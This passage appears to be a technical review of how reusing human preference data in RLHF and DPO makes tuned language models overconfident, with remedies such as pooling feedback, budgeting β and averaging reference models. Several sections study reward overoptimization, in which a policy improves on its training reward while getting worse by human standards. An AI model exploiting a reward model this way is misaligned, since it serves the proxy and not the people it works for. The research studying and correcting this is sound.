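Xie and colleagues conclude that SFT promotes calibration, because it fits the model's probabilities to frequencies in the data, and that GRPO and DPO cause overconfidence. The table supports only part of this. The released model had already been through reinforcement learning and was already overconfident, and both GRPO and DPO lowered its calibration error, though by much less than SFT did. An experiment starting from a base or SFT model would better test whether GRPO and DPO cause overconfidence.

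The released model was extremely overconfident. In one application, the system looked up documents whenever the model's confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because the model's confidence was almost always close to 0 or 1. After SFT, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%.

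For open-ended tasks such as trivia, Xie and colleagues asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the measure of confidence. This measure is between an answer probability and stated confidence. There is less evidence on stated confidence itself. Xie and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and co-authors as showing that reinforcement learning from human feedback causes systematic overconfidence, and *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) proposes recalibrating the reward model to reduce it. If a reward model gives higher scores to confident wording, a policy will learn to sound sure even when training uses each verdict only once.

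### Reward models trained for several epochs

Reward models offer the clearest evidence on implied preference probabilities. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that when reward models were trained only on helpfulness data, the probabilities implied by their scores very nearly matched how often people preferred each response. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. So fitting a reward model to preferences doesn't by itself produce overconfidence.

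Training for several epochs on the same pairs can cause overconfidence. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model for one epoch because more epochs quickly overfitted it and visibly worsened its loss on held-out pairs. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its enterprise model, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" in the second epoch. Cohere's developers therefore trained in two stages on different data. They also gave their most trusted pairs a target probability of 0.999 instead of 1, which makes the ideal reward gap about 6.9 instead of infinite. *RLBFF* (2025) also treats one epoch as the safe choice for Bradley-Terry models.

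*RewardBench 2* (2025) found otherwise. Eight of the 18 best reward models its developers trained had gone through two epochs, and longer training didn't inherently harm the policies tuned with them. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of measure. Suppose a reward model ranks 72% of new pairs correctly. If it gives each of its choices a probability of 72%, its average loss is 0.59. If it gives each one 99%, the loss is 1.30 with the same accuracy. A benchmark that mostly counts correct rankings can therefore miss overconfidence that raises the held-out loss.

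Accuracy can even improve while loss gets worse. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that when Olmo 3 trained repeatedly on the same reasoning examples, its loss on held-out examples rose substantially while its scores on reasoning benchmarks kept improving. The experiment used SFT, but it shows why better benchmark scores don't rule out overconfidence. Held-out loss is also an incomplete guide. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), small differences in loss between reward models trained for five epochs didn't predict which ones a policy would later exploit.

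In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured how much training on a pair changes the probability a reward model gives to the person's actual choice. They trained 25 copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama reward model on different subsets of the same data, so that each pair was in the training set of 20 copies and absent from the other five, and compared the average probability from each group. After three epochs, the average for most pairs was higher among the copies that had trained on them. Accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 65% after one epoch to 63% after three on one dataset, and from 72% to 69% on the other.

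The copies memorized mainly pairs in which people strongly preferred one response. They became very confident about these pairs during training but often failed to recognize similar ones they hadn't seen. On one dataset, the training loss encouraged larger gaps for pairs with a strong preference, which may explain some of this. Verhoeven and colleagues also fine-tuned every copy on the winning responses before fitting the reward, so the same verdicts shaped the model twice. Because they did this in every run, the results can't show its effect.

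Extra epochs can have the same result as double counting, though they aren't strictly double counting. If they double every reward gap and β stays the same, the tuned policy is as sharp as it would be after two rounds with the original reward.

### Overoptimization in DPO and related methods

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimization occurs even without a separate reward model. Overoptimization means that a policy gets worse by human standards as it improves on its training objective. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β for each method. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

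As β fell and the policy moved further from the reference, the win rate rose and then declined. The researchers fitted this with a formula from earlier work on reward models,

R(d) = d (a − b log d), where d = √KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

R is quality, measured here by win rate, and a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. The win rate declined less for larger models, and it declined less with IPO, which limits the shift for each pair, than with DPO.

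With the weakest constraints, models did best after only a quarter of the first epoch. DPO had not yet used any pair twice, so repeated epochs can't have caused the decline. Double counting is still possible, because the reference model may already have been trained on the winning responses, which the paper describes as usual.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues offer another explanation, that the preference pairs leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose one labeler prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged a third response, C. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy keeps the reference model's ratio between the probabilities of A and B, whether C's probability is zero or 99%. In a small simulation with one preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

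In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) divided a policy's responses by whether they contained any token that was effectively impossible at that point given the reward model's training data. Measured against a larger reward model, the original, smaller one judged 75.9% of comparisons correctly when responses stayed within the data but only 58.1% when they didn't. The share of responses outside the data grew as training went on. A policy can therefore become confident in bad responses by shifting toward ones the reward model scores unreliably.

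When *RewardBench 2* tuned the same policy with 17 reward models, those that started from a different model than the policy often gave worse results, even if they scored well on the benchmark. Using an unrelated reward model may therefore give worse results, even if its errors are more independent.

### Separating reuse from other causes

Policies can become concentrated without any preference data. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* traces this to the same effect that makes REINFORCE lose rare responses: training updates common outcomes faster than rare ones. As a result, a common answer gains probability relative to a rarer one that is equally good. Suppose two good answers have a reward of 1 and probabilities of 60% and 30%, and bad answers with a reward of 0 make up the other 10%. The average reward is 0.9, so both good answers exceed it by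 0.1, and the logarithm of the ratio of the more common answer's probability to the other's grows at a rate of 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. This growth slows as the bad answers disappear. In a grid world with a known reward and several equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one of them. Dividing each reward by the outcome's probability restored all the regions.

A KL penalty changes this result, because its optimum keeps the reference model's ratio between equally rewarded answers. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) confirmed this in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, using a toy problem with two equally good regions. GRPO kept both regions at every positive β they tried. Self-distillation, in which a copy of the model sees one of the model's own correct answers and then guides its training, collapsed onto one region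 at every β. Common answers are more likely to be used as the example, and the copy then favors similar answers. The feedback therefore reinforces the model's existing preferences, as it does when labelers reward familiar text.

Concentration can also spread to questions the model never answered correctly in training. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems reduced the variety of answers overall, and even more on problems the model hadn't solved.

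The network's limits also affect the outcome of DPO. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a policy with one adjustable parameter and three possible responses. Because the policy can't represent the true rewards, the outcome depends on how often each pair appears in the data, and with some counts DPO lowers the probability of the best response. In this example, repeating some pairs more than others would change the outcome, but repeating the whole dataset would not.

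To attribute overconfidence to reuse, an experiment has to keep these other causes constant. The table compares the studies that come closest.

| Study | Kept the same | Changed | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues | Base model and order of stages (Think and Instruct) | Training data | Variety of responses |
| Xie and colleagues | Starting model and data | Training method | Answer probabilities |
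| Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues | Dataset | β, loss and model size | Win rate and KL divergence |
| Verhoeven and colleagues | Training method | Whether a pair was in the training set | Implied preference |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Reward model | Resets and β | Reward from a larger model |
| Pan and colleagues | Method and number of pairs | Whether the second pass reused the first pass's pairs | Win rate |

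Only Pan and colleagues varied the reuse of preferences between the reference and the policy while keeping the rest of the training the same. But they measured win rates, which keep rising even as a policy becomes overconfident in the better response. None of the six studies computed a twice-tuned policy's implied preferences using the original SFT model as the reference and compared them with new human judgments.

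Such a check would need little new data. If a policy implies 94% agreement on pairs where the true agreement is 80%, 500 new verdicts would estimate the true figure to within about 3.5 points, enough to expose the gap. The check would show that the effects of the rounds had accumulated, but not whether reusing preferences caused the gap.

Finding that out would require comparing reused verdicts with verdicts from new labelers across many samples, and the difference would be small. In the example with 100 labelers, the implied preference would fall between 86% and 98% in 95% of samples if the verdicts were reused, and between 89% and 97% if the second run used new labelers.

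## Ways to prevent or correct double counting

Reusing feedback sharpens the policy and repeats the same sampling errors, and most remedies address only one of these problems. Suppose ten labelers compare responses A and B, and eight prefer A. Later, ten more compare them, and six prefer A. The original reference model writes A and B equally often, and the developers want the effect of one run at β = 1. The table gives the ideal result of four procedures.

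| Procedure | Odds of A to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Tune on batch 1 twice, with a reset in between | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Tune on batch 1, reset, tune on batch 2 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| The same, with β = 2 in both runs | 2.4 to 1 | 71% |
| Pool both batches and tune once | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |

Of all 20 labelers, 70% prefer A, so only the last two procedures give roughly the intended policy.

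### Separate data for the reference and the update

Developers can split the preference pairs by prompt, fit the reference model to one part, and tune the policy on the other. The sampling errors in the two parts are then independent and partly cancel.

Splitting does not prevent the sharpening. In the example, batch 1 makes the reference favor A by 4 to 1, and batch 2 multiplies this by 1.5, which gives 6 to 1. Neither batch supports odds that high. Cross-fitting, a common statistical technique that swaps the two halves and averages the results, doesn't help here. Fitting the reference to batch 2 and tuning on batch 1 also gives 6 to 1, so the average is the same. Splitting also means that each fit uses only part of the data.

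Developers have tried this on language models, though for other reasons. In *sDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) divided their preference data into chunks and ran DPO on one chunk at a time. The model from each step became both the reference and the starting policy for the next. They began with an SFT version of SOLAR, a 10.7-billion-parameter model, and trained it on about 12,000 pairs from OpenOrca, then about 60,000 from UltraFeedback. The table gives the average score on four multiple-choice benchmarks and the score on TruthfulQA, the one where scores changed most.

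| Training | Average | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 69.5 | 58.8 |
| DPO on all pairs at once | 72.7 | 67.9 |
| sDPO, one dataset after the other | 74.3 | 72.5 |
| sDPO, random chunks | 72.6 | 67.8 |

When sDPO used random chunks of the data, it did no better than ordinary DPO, so splitting the data does not explain the improvement. Kim and colleagues attribute it to training first on the dataset that the SFT model already ranked more accurately. The change in weighting could also explain it. OpenOrca supplies only a sixth of the pooled pairs, but sDPO gives each dataset its own training run and uses UltraFeedback last.

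Kim and colleagues also measured how much a reference model changes when it is trained on the preference pairs. On the UltraFeedback pairs, the average log-odds of the winner over the loser were −38.6 for the SFT model, −25.1 after training on OpenOrca alone, and 84.4 after training on UltraFeedback itself. At β = 0.1, the rise of about 109 between the last two figures would be an implicit reward gap of about 11, or an implied preference above 99.99%, far more than human agreement could justify. They warn that developers who adopt an open model as their reference may unknowingly choose one already trained on their pairs, since its training data are often unclear. A developer could check by comparing the model's log-odds on the planned pairs with its log-odds on newly collected pairs of the same kind.

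Pan and colleagues would see strict separation as a loss, because they want the reference to guide training as well as constrain it. They found no clear difference in their split-data test.

### Pooling the feedback and starting again

The most direct remedy for both problems is to keep all the preference pairs and, each time new feedback arrives, fit one reward to the full set and tune from the original reference model. In the example, this gives 14 verdicts for A and 6 for B, and the policy favors A by 2.3 to 1.

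Pooling also limits the harm from accidental duplicates. If batch 1 enters the pool twice, the pool has 22 verdicts for A and 8 for B, so the odds are 2.75 to 1. The duplicates give batch 1 too much weight compared with batch 2, but they can't push the odds beyond the 4 to 1 that batch 1 supports by itself.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early version. Anthropic used its best policy to collect new comparisons, mixed these with the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies on the mixture. To check that the benefit didn't come just from having more data, the researchers trained two 52-billion-parameter policies using reward datasets of equal size. One dataset had about 44,000 comparisons of responses from early models, and the other had about 15,000 from each of three sources, including the newer policies.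 Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second dataset.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared pooling with the alternatives over four rounds of preference collection and tuning on a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy. In place of human judges, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labeled responses to 1,000 instructions per round. The reward models that guided training had 70 million or 160 million parameters.

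When every round started from the SFT model, fitting the reward model to the pairs from all rounds gave better results than using only the latest pairs or a fixed-size sample from all rounds. The advantage was largest at KL divergences of 50 to 200 from the SFT model. Beyond about 200, the first-round policy's scores from the larger model fell sharply below zero, but the later policies' scores stayed positive with all three ways of combining the data.

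The starting point also mattered. One version began each round from the latest policy and penalized departures only from that policy, as in a reference reset, so divergence from the SFT model built up over the rounds. The policy got worse after the second round and didn't recover. Another version sampled pairs the same way but restarted from the SFT model each round, and it improved every time.

This supports restarting, but the benefit probably doesn't come from preventing double counting. Wolf and colleagues used β = 0.0001, so further rounds could hardly sharpen the ideal policy, as with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs, which left little to learn from in later rounds.

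Pooling requires developers to keep all the old pairs and discard the policy training from earlier rounds. After four equal rounds, the reward models have processed ten batches of pairs in total instead of four. In these experiments, the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained with every design.

### Keeping an account of β

Developers who can't pool the data can still control the sharpening. Suppose run k fits the reward r_k and uses penalty strength β_k, with a reference reset after each run. The ideal result is

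π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r₁(x, y)/β₁ + r₂(x, y)/β₂ + … ).

The inverses of the runs' β values add, as they do in Pre-DPO's two passes. Developers who want the total effect of one run at β should therefore choose values whose inverses sum to 1/β. The combined reward is then a weighted average of the separate rewards rather than their sum.

In the example, β = 2 in both runs satisfies the rule, since ½ + ½ = 1. The reward gap is half of log 4 plus half of log 1.5, which gives odds of 2.4 to 1. Pooling gives 2.3 to 1. The two differ slightly because averaging two log-odds isn't quite the same as taking the log-odds of the average. If batch 2 were a copy of batch 1, the same settings would give 4 to 1, the same as one run on batch 1. So the rule prevents excess sharpening even when nobody knows how much the batches overlap, though it can't make repeated verdicts more accurate.

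For batches of different sizes, each 1/β_k should be roughly proportional to the number of independent judgements. If batch 1 had 10 labelers and batch 2 had 30, β₁ would be 4 and β₂ would be 4/3.

The rule needs no extra computation, but it requires planning. If the target is β = 1 and the first run already used β = 1, any further run overshoots. If the target is β = 0.1, the values of 1/β across runs should add up to 10. A reference tuned at β = 0.2 contributes 5, so the next run should also use β = 0.2.

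In practice, training stops before the optimum, and fine-tuning on winning responses has no β, so developers would need to measure the sharpening directly by comparing the trained model's log-odds with the original model's. The margins that Bhandari and colleagues reported are measurements of this kind, but an average can miss changes in individual pairs. When they trained on verbosity after coherence, the coherence margin fell by only about a fifth, but the share of pairs on which the policy had moved towards the more coherent response fell from 66% to 57%, more than halfway back to chance.

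The experiments on resets described earlier chose β by search and didn't apply this rule.

### Dividing out the earlier contribution

If developers know what a batch contributed to the reference model, they can remove that contribution before using the batch again. Expectation propagation, an approximation method that Thomas Minka introduced in 2001, does something similar. It represents a posterior as the prior times one simple factor for each piece of data. To improve a factor, the algorithm divides it out of the current posterior, multiplies by the exact likelihood of that piece of data, and fits a new factor to the result. Each piece of data therefore counts only once, even if its factor is updated many times.

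Let π₀ be the original model, π₁ the model after batch 1, and π₂ the model after batch 2. Batch 1 contributed the ratio π₁/π₀, so the reference without it is

π_div(y|x) ∝ π₂(y|x) · π₀(y|x) / π₁(y|x).

With β = 1 in both runs, π₂ favors A by 6 to 1, and removing batch 1's ratio of 4 to 1 leaves the 1.5 to 1 that came from batch 2. Developers might remove batch 1 if they found errors in it and collected corrected verdicts. If the reference contains only the batch they want to remove, the calculation gives back π₀, so they can use that model directly.

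The division is easy in DPO because the loss uses only the reference's log-odds between two responses. The developers can add and subtract the log-odds of the three saved models, and the constant that would make the probabilities sum to one cancels. They can compute these numbers once, before training.

The ratio may not isolate what batch 1 contributed, because later training may have changed or erased part of what the model learned from it. Small errors also multiply over a long text. If the ratio is off by 1% per token in the same direction, it is off by a factor of about 7 after 200 tokens. None of the language model experiments described here used this kind of division.

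Darnieder (2011) worked out an exact version for priors that depend on the data, which Egidi, Pauli and Torelli (2017), in *Mixture Data-Dependent Priors*, explain. Let y be the data, θ the unknown quantity, and T(y) the summary of the data that the analyst used to choose the prior. The adjusted posterior is

p(θ|y) ∝ f(y|θ) · π(θ|T(y)) / g(T(y)|θ),

where f is the likelihood of all the data and g is the likelihood of the summary alone. Dividing by g removes the information that has already entered through the prior.

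In the coin example, suppose an analyst uses the posterior of 63% as the prior and then sees the same four tosses. The summary, "three heads in four tosses", has probability 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.42 for a bent one. The full sequence has probability 0.0625 for a fair coin and 0.105 for a bent one. Dividing the sequence's probability by the summary's gives ¼ for both coins, so the probability correctly stays at 63%. If the prior had used only the first two tosses, both heads, it would be 69%. The adjustment would then count only the last two tosses, again giving 63%.

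The formula assumes that the prior is what a Bayesian would really believe after seeing the summary, which isn't true of a prior that someone has merely centered on the data. In the earlier example, the prior was centered on a single measurement and had three times its standard deviation, and the ordinary update lowered coverage by only about one point. Darnieder's adjustment makes the error much larger, because it removes the measurement entirely and returns the prior, whose interval is about three times too wide.

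For a reference model, the "summary" is billions of trained weights, and nobody can compute how probable those weights would be under each hypothesis about people's preferences. Dividing by a saved model avoids this calculation, but it removes the contribution training made, which may differ from the one Bayes' rule would have made.

### Geometric averages of several references

Developers may have several candidate reference models that learned from overlapping feedback. Multiplying the models' probabilities would count the shared feedback more than once. A weighted geometric mean avoids this, and the usual objective produces such a mean when there are several references.

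Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, replace the single penalty with a weighted sum, β Σ α_i KL( π ‖ π_i ), where the weights α_i sum to one. Writing out the divergences gives

Σ α_i KL( π ‖ π_i ) = E[ log π(y|x) − Σ α_i log π_i(y|x) ], with y drawn from π.

Apart from a constant, this is the divergence from a single reference whose log-probability is the weighted average of the others. The best policy is therefore

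π(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^α₁ · π₂(y|x)^α₂ · … · exp( r(x, y)/β ).

If every reference contains the same factor, that factor appears with exponent α₁ + α₂ + … = 1. This holds for any factor, so developers don't need to know what the references share.

Suppose the original model favors A by 2 to 1. Tuning one copy on batch 1 gives 8 to 1, and tuning another on batch 2 gives 3 to 1. Multiplying these odds gives 24 to 1, which counts the original model's preference twice. Their geometric mean with equal weights is 4.9 to 1, which is the original 2 to 1 times the batches' average contribution of 2.4 to 1. If both copies had learned from batch 1, the product would be 64 to 1, while the geometric mean would stay at 8 to 1.

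Combining posteriors in this way protects statisticians against double counting but gives them wider intervals than necessary. Two independent measurements with variance 1 should give a combined variance of ½, but the geometric mean of their posteriors has variance 1. Its 95% interval contains the truth 99.4% of the time. For tuned policies this drawback largely disappears, because the fitted rewards should be averaged anyway.

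Averaging the references doesn't correct an overlap between them and the new reward. If both references favor A by 8 to 1 because of batch 1, tuning on batch 1 again at β = 1 gives 32 to 1. Developers can deal with this by including the original model in the average. Suppose the current policy reflects batches 1 and 2 equally, with a combined effect as strong as one run at β = 1, and a third batch of the same size arrives. Developers can form a reference with weight ⅔ on the current policy and ⅓ on the original model, then tune on the new batch at β = 3, so that each batch supplies a third of the final tilt.

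A geometric mean also favors responses that are plausible under all the references. If one reference gives a response probability 10⁻⁴⁰ and another gives it 10⁻⁶⁰, the equal-weight mean is 10⁻⁵⁰ before rescaling. A zero from any reference excludes the response. Aminian and colleagues show that penalizing the divergence in the opposite direction gives an ordinary average instead, which keeps every response with nonzero probability under at least one reference.

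They prove that the loss in the penalized objective from estimating the reward with n preference pairs shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The theorem assumes that the references are given and that labelers compare new responses drawn from the combined reference, so it doesn't cover references fitted to the same pairs. The bound's constant exceeds a trillion when rewards range from 0 to 5 and β = 1, so the bound shows how the loss scales with n but can't be used to work out how much data is enough.

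Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, tuned a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 preference pairs, using seven reference models of up to 14 billion parameters. An existing method weights each reference separately for every pair, based on the gap between the log-probabilities it assigns to the two responses. They object that this uses the same pair twice, to set the weights and to compute the loss, and propose setting the weights from held-out pairs or earlier batches instead.

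Their objection is only partly right. The existing weights use the absolute difference between the log-probabilities, which is the same whichever response was preferred, so the method uses the texts twice but the preference label only once.

The new weights beat the existing ones. But on one dataset, ordinary DPO with a single reference beat every method that used several, for six of the seven references. On the other, only one combined method did better, and its lead could have been due to chance. Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that one reference is enough and that it mainly keeps the text coherent. Their combined methods didn't use the exact geometric mean. One used a harmonic mean, which depends almost entirely on the reference that assigns the lowest probability, and the other added up separate DPO losses. They also didn't choose references with a known overlap in feedback, so their results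 are weak evidence on whether averaging prevents double counting.

### Calibrating the weight of the data

Another approach is to temper the likelihood by raising it to a power η, chosen so that the results are suitably confident. An analyst who started with a flat prior and counted the same data twice should end up with η = ½.

*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) compares four ways to choose the learning rate η when the model is wrong. One uses sequential prediction, and two match the information gain or spread that a correct model would produce. The fourth, Syring and Martin's generalized posterior calibration, targets coverage directly. It resamples the data with replacement many times, computes an interval from each resample, and adjusts η until 95% of the intervals contain the estimate from the original data. This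 method tended to give the most reliable coverage, though in some examples no choice of η could make up for a badly wrong model.

Resampling can lead to a badly wrong η when the prior already includes the data. Suppose x is the average of many readings and has a standard error of 1, and the prior is the posterior from those same readings. The correct η is 0. If the analyst resamples the readings but leaves the prior unchanged, the prior pulls every new interval towards x. At η = 1, the intervals contain x 99.4% of the time, so they look too cautious. The analyst therefore raises η until the intervals contain x 95% of the time, which happens at η = 1.62. The real coverage there is 77%, down from 83% at η = 1.

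If the analyst instead recomputes the prior from each resample, the search correctly ends at 0. Calibration can therefore detect double counting only if the analyst repeats the whole procedure on each resample. For a language model, this means training a new reference model and a new policy for each one, perhaps hundreds of times.

*Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (Sugasawa, 2026) presents a calibration method for ordinary statistical models that needs much less computation. The method gives the observations random weights instead of resampling them, adjusts one set of posterior samples to fit each set of weights, and draws new samples only when the old ones become unrepresentative. But the formulas keep the prior fixed, so the method would make the error just described if the prior had come from the same data. Sugasawa presents the justification as heuristic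 and doesn't claim a formal guarantee of coverage.

In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) prove formal guarantees that allow the power to depend on the data in any way. Under regularity conditions, the posterior becomes approximately normal around the maximum likelihood estimate if the power shrinks more slowly than 1/n. The posterior mean is close enough to that estimate for standard theory to apply if the power shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. With 10,000 observations, 1/n is 0.0001 and 1/√n is 0.01. Counting the data twice changes the power only by a factor of two, which doesn't affect whether either condition holds, so the guarantees can't be used to detect it.

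Their simulations also show that common ways of choosing the power behave very differently. In a regression with a missing variable, Bayesian cross-validation gave powers that fell roughly as 1/n. Ray and colleagues note that choosing the power by predictive accuracy can give an infinite value, which collapses the posterior to a point, as data cloning does.

*Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Lee, Liu and Nicholls, 2025) uses held-out data to compute a posterior for η itself, with one version for estimating parameters and another for predicting new observations. The estimation version favors values of η that give high probability to the best parameter value, as far as the held-out data reveal it. In a simple normal case with a flat prior, the best η is 4 if the original estimate is off by half a standard error, and 0.25 if it is off by two. The chosen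 η therefore reflects how close the original estimate happened to be, as well as any systematic overcounting.

These methods come from statistics, and their examples are much smaller than language models. Developers could apply them to a tuned policy by collecting new verdicts and comparing these with the policy's implied preferences, measured relative to the original model. For example, two runs at β = 1 on the same 100 labelers imply a 94% preference for A. If new labelers prefer A 80% of the time, the implied log-odds are twice as large as they should be, and the developers could retrain with β doubled in both runs. A single correction factor can't fix individual pairs that the model has memorized. Temperature scaling, a similar correction for answer probabilities, removed only about half of the miscalibration in Xiao, Hou and colleagues' tests.

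### Averaging over possible rewards and references

The remaining remedy is to keep a posterior over rewards and leave the original reference model unchanged. The developers update the posterior with new verdicts and tilt the reference once, using the current average reward. The table shows the results for a flat prior on the share of people who prefer A, with β = 1 and a reference that writes A and B equally often.

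| Verdicts entered | Odds from the best-fitting reward | Odds from the average reward |
|---|---|---|
| One for A | Infinite | 2.7 to 1 |
| Batch 1 (8 for A, 2 for B) | 4 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 |
| Batch 1, entered twice by mistake | 4 to 1 | 3.7 to 1 |
| Both batches (14 for A, 6 for B) | 2.3 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |

Double counting still makes the posterior over rewards too narrow, but it barely affects the policy. Entering batch 1 again raises the odds from 3.4 to 3.7, and further copies could never raise them past 4. With a reference reset, one repetition raises the odds from 4 to 16.

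Nobody can compute an exact posterior over the weights of a large reward model, so developers approximate it with an ensemble, a set of separately trained models. Wolf and colleagues averaged the scores of the reward models from all rounds and found no significant advantage over using the latest one alone. They also tried the lowest score in the ensemble, which penalizes responses that the models disagree about. Both methods improved considerably with larger reward models and came close to pooling by the fourth round. Every model must score each response, so scoring takes more compute with each round.

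This ensemble is only a loose substitute for a posterior, since each member learned from a different round's responses. An ensemble also can't reveal an error that all its members share. If they all learned from the same mistaken verdicts, they may all give nearly the same wrong reward.

The same reasoning applies to uncertainty about a reference that developers have fitted to feedback. Egidi and colleagues formalize Andrew Gelman's suggestion that a data-dependent prior approximates a hierarchical model, in which the prior's settings φ are themselves unknown. The full model uses

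p(θ, φ | y) ∝ p(y|θ) · p(θ|φ) · p(φ),

where the data appear only once. The approximation replaces φ with a single estimate from y, which is how empirical Bayes comes to understate its uncertainty. For language models, φ would stand for the reference model's weights, and the full calculation would average over many plausible reference models. Even a rough version would need several training runs on different samples of the feedback. It would also need a model that links those references to people's preferences, since a reference model describes responses and not rewards.
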